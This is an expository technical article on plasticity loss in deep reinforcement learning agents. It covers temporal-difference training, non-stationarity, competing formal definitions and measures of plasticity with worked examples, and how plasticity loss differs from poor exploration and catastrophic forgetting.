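# Plasticity loss in deep reinforcement learning agents: definition, symptoms and measurement

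## How a deep reinforcement learning agent learns, and why its training data keep changing

Plasticity is a neural network's ability to change its predictions to fit new data. Plasticity loss is a decline in that ability caused by earlier training. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and stores what it learns in a neural network, is especially prone to it. After many updates, the network may fit new experience more slowly or less closely than a network of the same design with fresh random weights, and the program's scores may then level off or fall. The cause is still in dispute. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causal mechanisms from theory. Later that year, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that many measurements correlate with plasticity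 loss but that nobody has clearly identified its cause.

### Rewards, returns and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent, the program that makes decisions, acts in an environment. At each time step the agent receives the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to its next state. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, used Breakout to introduce their game-playing agent. In this Atari game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle into a wall of bricks. The state is in practice the last few pictures on the screen, since a single picture does not show which way the ball is moving. The actions are the moves of the paddle, and the reward is the change in the score.

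The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common choice, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now.

A policy, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state. A value function gives the expected return under a policy. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An agent that knew the correct action values for the best possible policy could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value.

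### Training on a bootstrapped target

No agent starts with those values, so it has to estimate them. It could play each game to the end and add up the rewards, but that is slow and the sums vary a great deal from game to game. Temporal-difference learning takes a shortcut. It uses one real reward and lets the agent's own estimate for the next state stand in for everything after that. This is bootstrapping, and the result is a bootstrapped target:

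$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \bar\theta)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available in that state, and $\bar\theta$ are the weights of the network that supplies the estimate. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the main network to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$, treating $y$ as a constant.

Suppose the current estimate $Q(s,a)$ is 2.0, the agent receives a reward of 1, the highest estimate for any action in the next state is 3.0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 3.0 = 3.7$, and the difference between the target and the estimate, called the temporal-difference error, is 1.7. If the agent kept its estimates in a table and used a step size of 0.1, the entry would change to $2.0 + 0.1 \times 1.7 = 2.17$. In a neural network, the update changes weights that all states share, so estimates for other states change too,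 possibly including the 3.0 used in the target.

That feedback can make training unstable, so most agents of this kind compute their targets with a target network, a delayed copy of the main network. Some agents copy the weights across at intervals, while others move the copy gradually. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) moved it 0.5% of the way towards the current weights at each update. They found that a much faster copy could destabilize training and a much slower one slowed learning. Researchers still choose how quickly to update the copy largely by trial and error. In *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) call the update frequency a central stabilizing mechanism that remains poorly understood.

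### Layers, features and the optimizer

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network whose input was four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels. The images went through two layers of image filters and one layer of 256 neurons, and the final layer produced one value for each possible action.

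That network and most others discussed here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their nonlinear function. It leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is also zero for negative sums, so an input that makes a neuron's sum negative provides no signal for adjusting the weights that feed that neuron.

The outputs of the last hidden layer are the network's features, $\phi(s)$. The final layer only takes weighted sums of them, $Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot \phi(s)$, with one set of weights $w_a$ for each action. If two states have almost the same features, the final layer needs very large weights to give them clearly different values.

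Training uses the gradient, which lists the slope of the error with respect to each of the network's weights. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, usually computed on a small random sample of the data called a minibatch. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Adam, the optimizer Haarnoja and colleagues used, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight by a learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. A weight with small but steady gradients therefore moves about as fast as one with large gradients. Because the averages still reflect earlier training, an experiment that replaces a network's weights with fresh ones often has to reset the optimizer too.

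### Three agents and their use of experience

Three agents recur in this research. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues learns action values by the rule above and suits tasks with a short list of actions, such as the buttons on a game controller. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. Soft actor-critic (SAC) handles continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. One network, the actor, holds the policy, and other networks, the critics, estimate values. The objective includes a bonus for acting as randomly as the task allows. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, also trains a policy alongside a value function, but it uses its data differently.

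DQN and SAC are off-policy, which means they can learn from actions that an earlier version of the policy chose. They save each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and draw random minibatches from it. PPO is on-policy. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes several passes over it, then discards it and collects another. To keep the policy close to the one that collected the batch, PPO's objective removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction. A limit of 20% worked best in tests by Schulman and colleagues.

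The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates an off-policy agent makes per environment step. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) lists a ratio of 0.25 for the original DQN, which is one update every four steps, and 1 for SAC. Because each update uses a whole minibatch, SAC uses each transition about 256 times on average with minibatches of 256, and DQN uses each about eight times with minibatches of 32.

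The agent replays early transitions far more often than average and late ones far less often. SAC's standard buffer holds a million transitions, so none are discarded in a run of a million steps. If the agent samples evenly from whatever the buffer holds, it draws the transition from step 1,000 about 1,770 times by the end of the run, and the one from step 900,000 about 27 times. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) warned in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this skew may lead an agent to fit its first experiences too closely and never recover.

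Raising the ratio often lowers performance in practice, even though it is meant to help the agent learn more from the same amount of experience, which is often hard to collect. Klein and colleagues think that high ratios amplify plasticity loss rather than cause it, since the loss also occurs at ordinary ratios, for example in a standard variant of DQN on the Atari games Phoenix and Space Invaders. That seems right, but it leaves the underlying cause of the loss unexplained.

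Most of the experiments use three families of tasks. Atari is a collection of Atari 2600 video games, which agents usually play from screen pixels. MuJoCo is a physics engine, and researchers also use the name for a set of simulated robot tasks that run on it, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move forward. The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of continuous control tasks in which the agent works from body measurements or from pixels. Its dog and humanoid tasks are particularly hard to learn.

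### Two sources of change

In supervised learning, such as labelling photographs, people fix the inputs and the correct answers before training begins. A reinforcement learning agent changes both as it learns. This change is called non-stationarity, and it occurs even when the rules of the environment stay the same.

The network's inputs are non-stationary because the policy determines which states the agent visits, and the policy changes during training. An untrained agent acting at random stays close to where each game starts, while a better one reaches states the network has not evaluated before. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, samples from the left-hand side dominate the training data when moving left looks like the best action, and samples from the right dominate when the preference switches. A replay buffer smooths these shifts by mixing data from many past policies, but the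 mixture still changes over time. Some games also introduce new objects or scenes as play goes on.

Target non-stationarity comes from changes in the values, and *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two causes. First, a better policy earns more from the same state, so the state's true value changes. Second, the bootstrapped target would change even under a fixed policy, because the estimates used to compute it change. In the earlier example, if the estimate for the next state rises from 3.0 to 4.0, the target for the same state, action and reward rises from 3.7 to 4.6. A target network delays this change but does not prevent it.

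Changes in the training data can harm a network even after they stop. Igl and colleagues showed this with an image classifier, where they could control the changes exactly. They trained it for 2,500 passes over CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and changed the data only during the first 1,000. In one version, the network began with a fraction of the images and received the rest gradually. In another, all the labels began wrong and the researchers gradually corrected them. In a third, the wrong labels also changed at every pass. All three networks ended with almost the same accuracy on the training images as a network trained on clean data throughout, but they did markedly worse on new images, even after 1,500 passes over clean data.

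So early changes in the training data can permanently harm a network, though in that experiment the network generalized worse but could still fit the training data. Juliani and Ash later found that PPO's performance in both training and testing fell as non-stationarity increased, according to a summary by Klein and colleagues.

Researchers disagree about whether changing inputs or changing targets do more damage. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a fixed set of recorded data, so that the inputs could not shift. Nearly inactive neurons still accumulated, and their number fell only when the researchers also fixed the targets, which suggests that the changing targets were responsible. According to Klein and colleagues, Elsayed and Mahmood argue that changing inputs do more damage, because new targets should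 in principle require changes only to the output layer, whereas new inputs may force the network to relearn its features. The experiment does not settle the disagreement, because counting inactive neurons does not directly measure how well a network can learn.

### Earlier names

Researchers used several names for the phenomenon before "plasticity loss" became the usual one. The names differ slightly in meaning because each research group started from a different symptom.

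In October 2020, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues described large networks that come to behave like small ones in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used "implicit under-parameterization" to mean that the features shrink into fewer and fewer independent directions when a network trains on bootstrapped targets. In April 2022, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney used "capacity loss" in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* to mean that a network becomes worse at fitting new targets after fitting a long sequence of them. Of the older terms, this is the closest to plasticity loss as researchers now use it. In May 2022, Nikishin and colleagues described a "primacy bias", a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. This definition assumes that overfitting is the cause of the problem.

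Klein and colleagues group all three lines of work under the term plasticity loss, but they note that the literature has no single definition of it and propose their own.

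## Definitions of plasticity and its loss

Researchers measure plasticity by how fast a network learns, how well it performs after a fixed amount of training, or how it compares with a randomly initialized network (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*). Most formal definitions use the same basic procedure: start from the weights of a trained network, train it on new targets for a while, and record the remaining error. They differ in which targets to use, how long to train, and what to compare the remaining error with.

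### Target-fitting capacity

Two networks can produce the same outputs but differ in how easily they learn. In 2022 Lyle and colleagues gave the example of two networks that output zero for every input, one because its final-layer weights are zero and the other because all its ReLU neurons are stuck at zero. The gradient for a final-layer weight is proportional to the feature that the weight multiplies. The first network's final layer therefore starts to learn at the first update, provided its features are not zero, while the second network's gradients are zero and its weights do not change.

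Their measure, target-fitting capacity, therefore looks at the network after further training:

$$\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{N},\mathcal{O},\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim P_{\mathcal{F}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_X}\big[(g_{\theta'}(x)-f(x))^2\big]\Big], \qquad \theta' = \mathcal{O}(\theta_0, P_X, f)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, with architecture $g$ and starting weights $\theta_0$, which can come from any checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). $\mathcal{D}$ combines a distribution $P_X$ over inputs $x$, such as states from a replay buffer, with a distribution $P_{\mathcal{F}}$ over target functions $f$, each of which assigns a number to every input. $\mathcal{O}$ is the optimizer and its training budget, $\theta'$ are the weights it produces, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The network is trained on a randomly drawn target function, and its mean squared error is then averaged over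 many such functions.

Despite its name, the quantity is an error, so a lower number means more capacity. It describes a single network, so to show capacity loss, a researcher has to compute it for a series of checkpoints and see it rise. Lyle and colleagues leave the budget and the target distribution open and accept that different choices give different notions of capacity.

### Plasticity as a baseline minus a loss

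A year later, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, turned the measure round so that a higher number means a more adaptable network:

$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell\sim\mathcal{L}}\big[\ell(\theta_t^*)\big], \qquad \theta_t^* = \mathcal{O}(\theta_t,\ell)$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the network's weights at time $t$, $\ell$ is a loss function drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{L}$ of objectives, and $\theta_t^*$ are the weights the optimizer $\mathcal{O}$ reaches from $\theta_t$. These need not be the best weights for the objective, since $\mathcal{O}$ could be as little as five steps of gradient descent. Plasticity therefore differs from the older idea of what a network could represent with the right weights. A network with a billion weights could represent a huge range of functions, but if all its neurons are saturated, gradient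 descent will not find them.

The baseline $b$ is the loss of a simple predictor. For regression, the paper uses the variance of the targets, which is the loss of a predictor that always outputs their mean. A score of zero means the network ended up no better than this constant predictor, and a score of $b$ means a perfect fit.

The loss of plasticity is the change in this score since the start of training:

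$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t)-\mathcal{P}(\theta_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_0^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_t^*)\big]$$

The baseline cancels, so its value affects each score but not the difference between them. The result is negative when plasticity has fallen.

The paper's targets are $a + \sin(10^5 f(x;\omega_0))$, where $f(x;\omega_0)$ is the output of a separate network with random weights $\omega_0$. Multiplying that output by 100,000 before taking the sine gives even similar states unrelated targets. The offset $a$ is the tested network's own average prediction. Without this offset, the targets would be centred on zero, which would favour a fresh network because an agent's value estimates usually drift away from zero as it finds rewards.

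### The gap between a pretrained and a fresh network

Both of those definitions concern the data on which the network trains. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, had earlier asked about new data. They define a generalisation gap in words, which in symbols is

$$\text{gap} = A(\theta_{\text{pre}}^*) - A(\theta_{\text{fresh}}^*)$$

where $A$ is accuracy on unseen examples. The weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}^*$ belong to a network that learned other data before the final task, and $\theta_{\text{fresh}}^*$ to one that started the final task from random weights. A negative gap means that the earlier training did harm.

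The definition deliberately puts no limit on the number of updates. Berariu and colleagues distinguish networks that cannot reduce the training error, networks that reduce it slowly, and networks that fit the training data perfectly but do worse on new data. They study only the last kind, so the speed of learning does not matter. In the terms now common, they measure generalizability (performance on unseen data after training) rather than trainability (the ability to reduce the loss on the training data). In practice, they trained each image classifier for 500 passes over CIFAR-10 on the final task. Pretraining on half of the images produced a negative gap even when it lasted only five to ten passes.

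### The unified definition

Klein and colleagues tried to fit these definitions into one. Number the tasks that a network meets from 1 to $T$. The average loss of weights $\theta$ on task $t$ is

$$c^{(t)}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^{(t)}}\big[L^{(t)}(g_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

where $P^{(t)}$ is the task's distribution of inputs $x$ and targets $y$, $L^{(t)}$ is its loss function and $g_\theta$ is the network. On each task the weights change in two steps:

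$$\theta^{(t)\prime} = \mathcal{I}(\theta^{(t)},P^{(t)},L^{(t)}), \qquad \theta^{(t+1)} = \mathcal{O}(\theta^{(t)\prime},P^{(t)},L^{(t)})$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is an intervention, meaning any change to the weights apart from ordinary training, such as resetting inactive neurons. $\mathcal{O}$ is again the optimizer, with or without a budget. The loss of plasticity compares the result on the last task with that of a fresh network trained on the last task alone:

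$$C = c^{(T)}\big(\theta^{(T+1)}\big) - c^{(T)}\big(\tilde\theta^{(T)}\big), \qquad \tilde\theta^{(T)} = \mathcal{O}(\theta^{\text{init}},P^{(T)},L^{(T)})$$

The weights $\theta^{\text{init}}$ are random. A positive $C$ means the network has lost plasticity. $C$ does not depend on performance on earlier tasks. For a reinforcement learning agent, tasks 1 to $T-1$ can represent successive periods of training, and task $T$ can be a new prediction problem used as a test.

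Klein and colleagues present the earlier definitions as special cases of their own, which is broadly right, but some details differ. Target-fitting capacity subtracts no baseline, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The 2023 definition subtracts the result for the same network at the start of its training, while theirs subtracts the result for a newly initialized network. Berariu and colleagues' gap depends entirely on whether the network trained on the examples in the final test. Klein and colleagues' notation doesn't specify this, because it gives the optimizer the same distribution that is used to measure the loss.

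### A worked example, and the choice of budget

Suppose the targets in a test have a variance of 1.0. After 2,000 updates, an agent's initial network reaches a loss of 0.10, and a checkpoint from late in its training reaches 0.35. Under the 2023 definition, plasticity is $1.0-0.10=0.90$ for the initial network and $1.0-0.35=0.65$ for the checkpoint, so the loss of plasticity is $0.65-0.90=-0.25$. If a fresh network also ends at 0.10, Klein and colleagues' definition gives $0.35-0.10=+0.25$. The decline is the same, but the signs are opposite, which is easy to miss when comparing papers.

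If training instead runs for 20,000 updates and both networks reach 0.05, each has a plasticity of 0.95, and both definitions give a plasticity loss of zero. The test starts from the same weights and uses the same targets as before, with only the number of updates changed.

The difference is also hard to see with a very short budget, because neither network has had time to learn. If both start at a loss of 1.0 and approach 0.05 exponentially, at rates that match the figures above, the gap between their losses peaks at about 0.32 after around 1,050 updates. It falls to 0.25 by update 2,000 and is almost zero by update 20,000.

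Published budgets vary by at least a factor of 25. Lyle and colleagues used 50,000 updates in 2022 and 2,000 in 2023, choosing the smaller number because it saved time and still let fresh networks solve the task. There is a good argument for using a short budget with agents. Lyle (2022) points out in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that a value-based agent's targets change before its network has converged on them. A network that needs 20,000 updates to fit its targets is of little use if they change after 2,000.

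One definition does without a budget. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, define plasticity loss as a trap. Picture all possible settings of the weights as a space, and a smooth surface $\mathcal{M}$ inside it. The surface causes loss of plasticity if the gradient at every point of $\mathcal{M}$ lies along the surface:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)\in T_\theta\mathcal{M} \quad\text{for all } \theta\in\mathcal{M}$$

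$T_\theta\mathcal{M}$ is the set of directions that stay on the surface $\mathcal{M}$ at $\theta$. If the gradient lies in this set at every point on the surface, weights that follow it can never leave. This happens when neurons are stuck at zero. It also happens when neurons have become exact copies of one another, because identical neurons receive identical updates.

This definition explains why more training may fail to help, and it needs no comparison network or test targets. But it is a poor measure of plasticity loss, because a large network with a single dead neuron satisfies it and may still learn well, while a network that learns ten times too slowly may not satisfy it. The traps can also be fragile. In one of the paper's experiments with copied neurons, the network began to escape after a little noise was added to a single gradient step.

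### Measuring the share of the loss removed

Several later definitions ask what fraction of its starting loss a network can remove. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, apply the idea to one example and one update:

$$p = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\ell_{\text{after}}}{\max(\ell_{\text{before}},\ \epsilon)}\right)$$

$\ell_{\text{before}}$ and $\ell_{\text{after}}$ are the network's losses on the example before and after the update, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result is 1 if the update fits the example exactly and 0 if it makes no progress. Wang and colleagues compute the same fraction from the loss on a whole task before and after $k$ updates. They call it the $k$-step gain and set it to 0 when the starting loss is zero. They divide by the starting loss because a network close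 to convergence has little loss left to remove, so its small absolute improvement would otherwise make it seem to lack plasticity.

Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, go further and first subtract the lowest loss that the architecture could reach with any weights. A small network may fail at a task because no setting of its weights would solve it, and they do not want to count that as a lack of plasticity. With $\Delta_\tau(\theta)$ for the loss on task $\tau$ above that minimum, and $\theta_t^\tau$ for the weights after a budget $t$, plasticity is

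$$\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{T},t}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[1-\frac{\Delta_\tau(\theta_t^\tau)}{\Delta_\tau(\theta)}\right]$$

averaged over a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of tasks. The separation is clean on paper, but nobody knows the minimum for a realistic network.

Rosseau and colleagues also suggest averaging over all budgets instead of picking one, with weights that shrink as the budget grows: $(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{T},t}(\theta)$. For the exponential curves in the worked example, with 0.05 as the lowest achievable loss, $\gamma=0.999$ gives about 0.60 for the initial network and 0.37 for the checkpoint. With $\gamma=0.99999$ the figures are 0.99 and 0.98, so the comparison depends on the choice of $\gamma$ as it would on the choice of a single budget.

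Dividing by the starting loss can also mislead. Suppose a checkpoint's value estimates have a standard deviation of 3 across states, while a fresh network outputs nearly the same value everywhere. On the 2023 sine targets, whose variance is about 0.5, the fresh network starts at a loss of about 0.5. The checkpoint starts at about 9.5, because the variance of its own estimates, 9, is added to that of the targets. If both end at a loss of 0.3, they are equally plastic under the 2023 definition, but the checkpoint has removed 97% of its starting loss and the fresh network only 40%.

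To get comparable scores for SAC agents at different stages of training, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, set each target to the network's current prediction plus the sine of a random angle. Every checkpoint therefore starts from about the same loss, but the targets differ between networks, and no network has to discard its old estimates. The method may understate the problem, since Lyle and colleagues found in 2023 that plasticity loss occurs most reliably when a network must overwrite its earlier predictions.

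### Targets, optimizer and comparison network

Every choice of targets affects the measured plasticity. The 2023 paper argues for random targets because they favour no particular future task, but notes that another distribution might give different numbers. Wang and colleagues show how large the difference can be by constructing a small ReLU network and a set of labels for which the gradient is exactly zero, so the network learns nothing at any learning rate, however long it trains. A wide enough network with random hidden weights can remove almost all of the loss on the same labels in one step. Yet the stuck network would start learning immediately if the labels varied in a direction that its features cover. An average over random targets would obscure this difference between tasks.

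Some studies avoid artificial targets and compare how well a network learns each task in a sequence. This comparison is valid only if the tasks are equally hard, so *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests every checkpoint on the same held-out task.

The optimizer matters because it stores information about past gradients. With Adam's usual settings, the running average of the squared gradients adapts about a hundred times more slowly than the running average of the gradients. If a weight's gradient jumps from 0.001 to 1 and stays there, the tenth step after the jump is about 6.5 times the learning rate, whereas a newly started Adam would take steps of about one learning rate. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues saw such oversized steps wreck a network after they reshuffled the labels of an image data set it had memorized. A plasticity test therefore measures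 the network and its optimizer together unless it clears the old averages, in which case it measures the weights alone. Target-fitting capacity is measured from the current optimizer state, but Berariu and colleagues cleared that state in their tests.

The comparison network can be the agent's own network at its initial weights or a freshly initialized one. Using the initial weights keeps the network the same, but they may happen to train unusually well or badly. Fresh networks also vary, so it makes sense to average over several. If five of them end the test in the worked example at losses between 0.08 and 0.14, Klein and colleagues' measure ranges from 0.27 down to 0.21.

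Comparing a trained network with a freshly initialized one can hide plasticity loss when the new task resembles the old ones. The trained network may already have useful features, and this advantage can cancel a real decline in its ability to change. A difference of zero between the networks may then mean either that neither effect occurred or that the two were equally large. Random targets reduce this problem because features learned on earlier tasks don't help the network fit them.

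### A network that can only output zero

The choice of targets matters most in a case that Lyle and colleagues described in 2022. An agent has not yet found any reward in a game, and its network's features are zero for every state, so its value estimates are all zero whatever the final-layer weights. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bootstrapped target is $0+0.99\times 0=0$, so the network fits its targets perfectly. It is nevertheless unable to learn, so its estimates would stay at zero even if the agent found a reward and the target changed.

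The table applies each definition to this network, first using the agent's own targets and then using random targets with mean zero and variance 0.5. It assumes a fresh network ends at a loss of 0.01 on the agent's targets and 0.05 on the random ones.

| Measure | Agent's own targets | Random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Target-fitting capacity (lower is better) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change in plasticity, 2023 definition (negative means loss) | +0.01 | −0.45 |
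| Unified definition (positive means loss) | −0.01 | +0.45 |
| Sample plasticity (0 to 1) | 1 | 0 |
| $k$-step gain | 0 | 0 |
| Share of achievable loss removed | undefined | 0 |

On the agent's own targets, the dead network gets a perfect score for both target-fitting capacity and sample plasticity, and it scores slightly higher than a fresh network on two other measures. Its $k$-step gain is zero, but only by convention, and a healthy network that had just finished fitting its targets would also score zero. On random targets, every measure detects the failure. Random targets also distinguish the dead network from one that outputs the same values because its final weights happen to be zero but would still learn.

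For this reason, Lyle and colleagues used targets that do not depend on the network under test. In the thesis version, Lyle adds longer budgets as a precaution, but a longer budget changes nothing in this case because the loss is zero from the start. However, the ability to fit random targets is only a proxy for the ability an agent needs, which is to fit its own future targets quickly.

### The agent's control over its data

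All these measures treat learning as supervised fitting, in which the network is given inputs and targets to fit. A reinforcement learning agent also produces its own data, and Lyle describes a loop in which better predictions lead to more informative behaviour, which supplies the information for better predictions. The measures leave this loop out. In Klein and colleagues' definition, the trained and the fresh network receive the same distribution $P^{(T)}$. If that distribution comes from the trained agent's replay buffer, the fresh network learns from states that it could not have reached by itself. Two agents with equally plastic networks may also go on to learn very different amounts if one keeps trying new actions and the other repeats itself.

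Supervised definitions leave out the agent's data collection, which is defensible because it isolates the network's ability to learn. If the fresh network had to collect its own data, researchers could not tell whether a poor result came from poor exploration or a rigid network. Measuring the agent's return brings data collection back in, along with everything else that affects the return. *AltNet* (2025), a paper on keeping agents adaptable, uses performance as a proxy for plasticity, on the grounds that researchers have not identified the underlying cause and so cannot easily check for it directly. The supervised definitions seem the better choice for questions about the network, but they do not describe the plasticity of an agent.

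### Plasticity as information from observations to actions

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity for the agent as a whole. Their agent is any rule that turns a history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action, and their environment is any rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next observation. The definition mentions no network, loss function or optimizer. It asks how much the agent's observations influence its actions:

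$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda,\mathcal{E}) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\ \mathbb{I}(O_{a:b}\to A_{c:d})$$

$$\mathbb{I}(O_{a:b}\to A_{c:d})=\sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d}\mathbb{I}\big(O_{a:\min(b,i)};\,A_i \,\big|\, O_{1:a-1},A_{1:i-1}\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the agent, $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of environments, $O_{a:b}$ are the observations from step $a$ to step $b$, and $A_{c:d}$ are the actions from step $c$ to step $d$. Each term of the sum is a mutual information, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about action $A_i$ the observations remove when the earlier actions and everything observed before step $a$ are already known. The maximum is over the environments in $\mathcal{E}$, so it gives the agent's plasticity in the environment where the observations influence its actions most, and it has no effect if $\mathcal{E}$ contains only one environment.

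In a simple example, a lamp is on or off with equal probability at each step, and an agent presses one of two buttons. If the agent presses left when the lamp is on and right when it is off, its plasticity is one bit per step. If it always presses left, or chooses at random regardless of the lamp, its plasticity is zero.

Empowerment measures an agent's control over its data. It is the same kind of quantity as plasticity, but runs from actions to observations, so an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over it. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment trade off, because their sum over the same stretches of time cannot exceed a limit set by the length of the stretches and the number of possible observations and actions. In their example, a mouse is in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the light is random and the lever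 does nothing, so the mouse can learn from the light but not affect it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light.

This definition is so general that it no longer singles out learning. The agent with the lamp counts as plastic even though it follows a fixed rule and never improves. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, computed which behaviour maximizes this kind of plasticity in small environments. In a problem with two states and two actions, it was a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a grid with a quiet room and a room where every action leads to a random square, the agent went to the random room.

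This is a serious defect for studying plasticity loss. A trained DQN agent with frozen weights still reacts to what is on the screen, so it can score high even though it has stopped learning. A newly initialized policy network usually gives nearly the same action probabilities in every state, so it would score close to zero. The measure may well rise during training while the network's ability to learn falls. It is also zero in any fully deterministic environment, because the agent's actions then determine every observation, so the observations add no new information.

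The formula can be changed or supplemented to account for learning. Abel and colleagues note that one can replace the actions in it with the agent's policy or its internal state. The policy version would give zero for an agent with frozen weights. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), a research agenda for curious agents, keeps the original formula but reports its value alongside the size of the weight changes, to distinguish learning from mere reaction.

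An earlier proposal counts only information that helps predict the future. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define implasticity as $\mathbb{I}(H_{s+1:\infty};O_s\mid U_s)$, the information about the future $H_{s+1:\infty}$ that the current observation $O_s$ contains and the agent's internal state $U_s$ lacks. Ignoring pure noise therefore does not increase implasticity. But they derive this form for a supervised problem in which each input is independent of everything before it, so the agent again has no control over its data.

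None of the information measures is practical for deep networks yet. Abel and colleagues leave efficient estimators to future work, and the largest environment Lucas and Precup solved has 35 states. Experiments on deep agents therefore still rely on returns, tests with new targets, or signs inside the network.

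## What plasticity loss is not: forgetting, overfitting, poor exploration and too small a network

An agent's score can stop rising for reasons other than plasticity loss. The agent may lack the experience it needs, or it may lose old skills as it learns new ones. Its network may be too small, or the game may have become harder. Overfitting to early data is harder to separate from plasticity loss because, in one influential account, it is the reason agents stop learning.

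In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of rooms, avoiding obstacles and collecting keys, and rewards are rare. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on this game with a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent quickly scored 6,600 points but got no further in 200 million frames of play.

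### Poor exploration

If plasticity loss caused the plateau, the agent's data would contain the experience needed to score more, and a fresh network could learn from it. Poor exploration would leave that experience out of the data, so a fresh network would get stuck too. One way to tell them apart is to check the replay buffer. Fedus and colleagues found experience from beyond the plateau there, so poor exploration was not holding the agent back. Nikishin and colleagues studied a task where the agent must swing a pole upright and rarely earns a reward. One agent had made no progress, although about 2% of its stored trajectories reached the goal.

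Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, turns this check into a number:

$$\text{gap} = V^{\hat\pi^*}(s_0) - V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $\pi_\theta$ is the learned policy, and $\hat\pi^*$ is a policy that replays the best sequence of actions in the agent's whole history. A large gap means the agent found good behaviour but failed to learn it, while a small gap points to poor exploration. In tests with DQN and PPO, the best experience scored two to three times as high as the learned policy.

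The estimate assumes a deterministic environment, where the same actions always earn the same return. In other environments, part of the gap is due to luck. If an agent's returns vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the best of 1,000 episodes will be about 165 even if the agent has nothing left to learn. A large gap can also have causes other than plasticity loss, such as forgetting or a network that is too small. A small gap does not rule out plasticity loss, because an agent that stops learning early may never collect any good experience.

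### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on new data overwrites what a network learned before. The network may still learn new skills well, whereas plasticity loss slows or prevents new learning and may leave old skills intact. A researcher can tell them apart by testing the agent again on old situations and, separately, training a copy of it on new ones.

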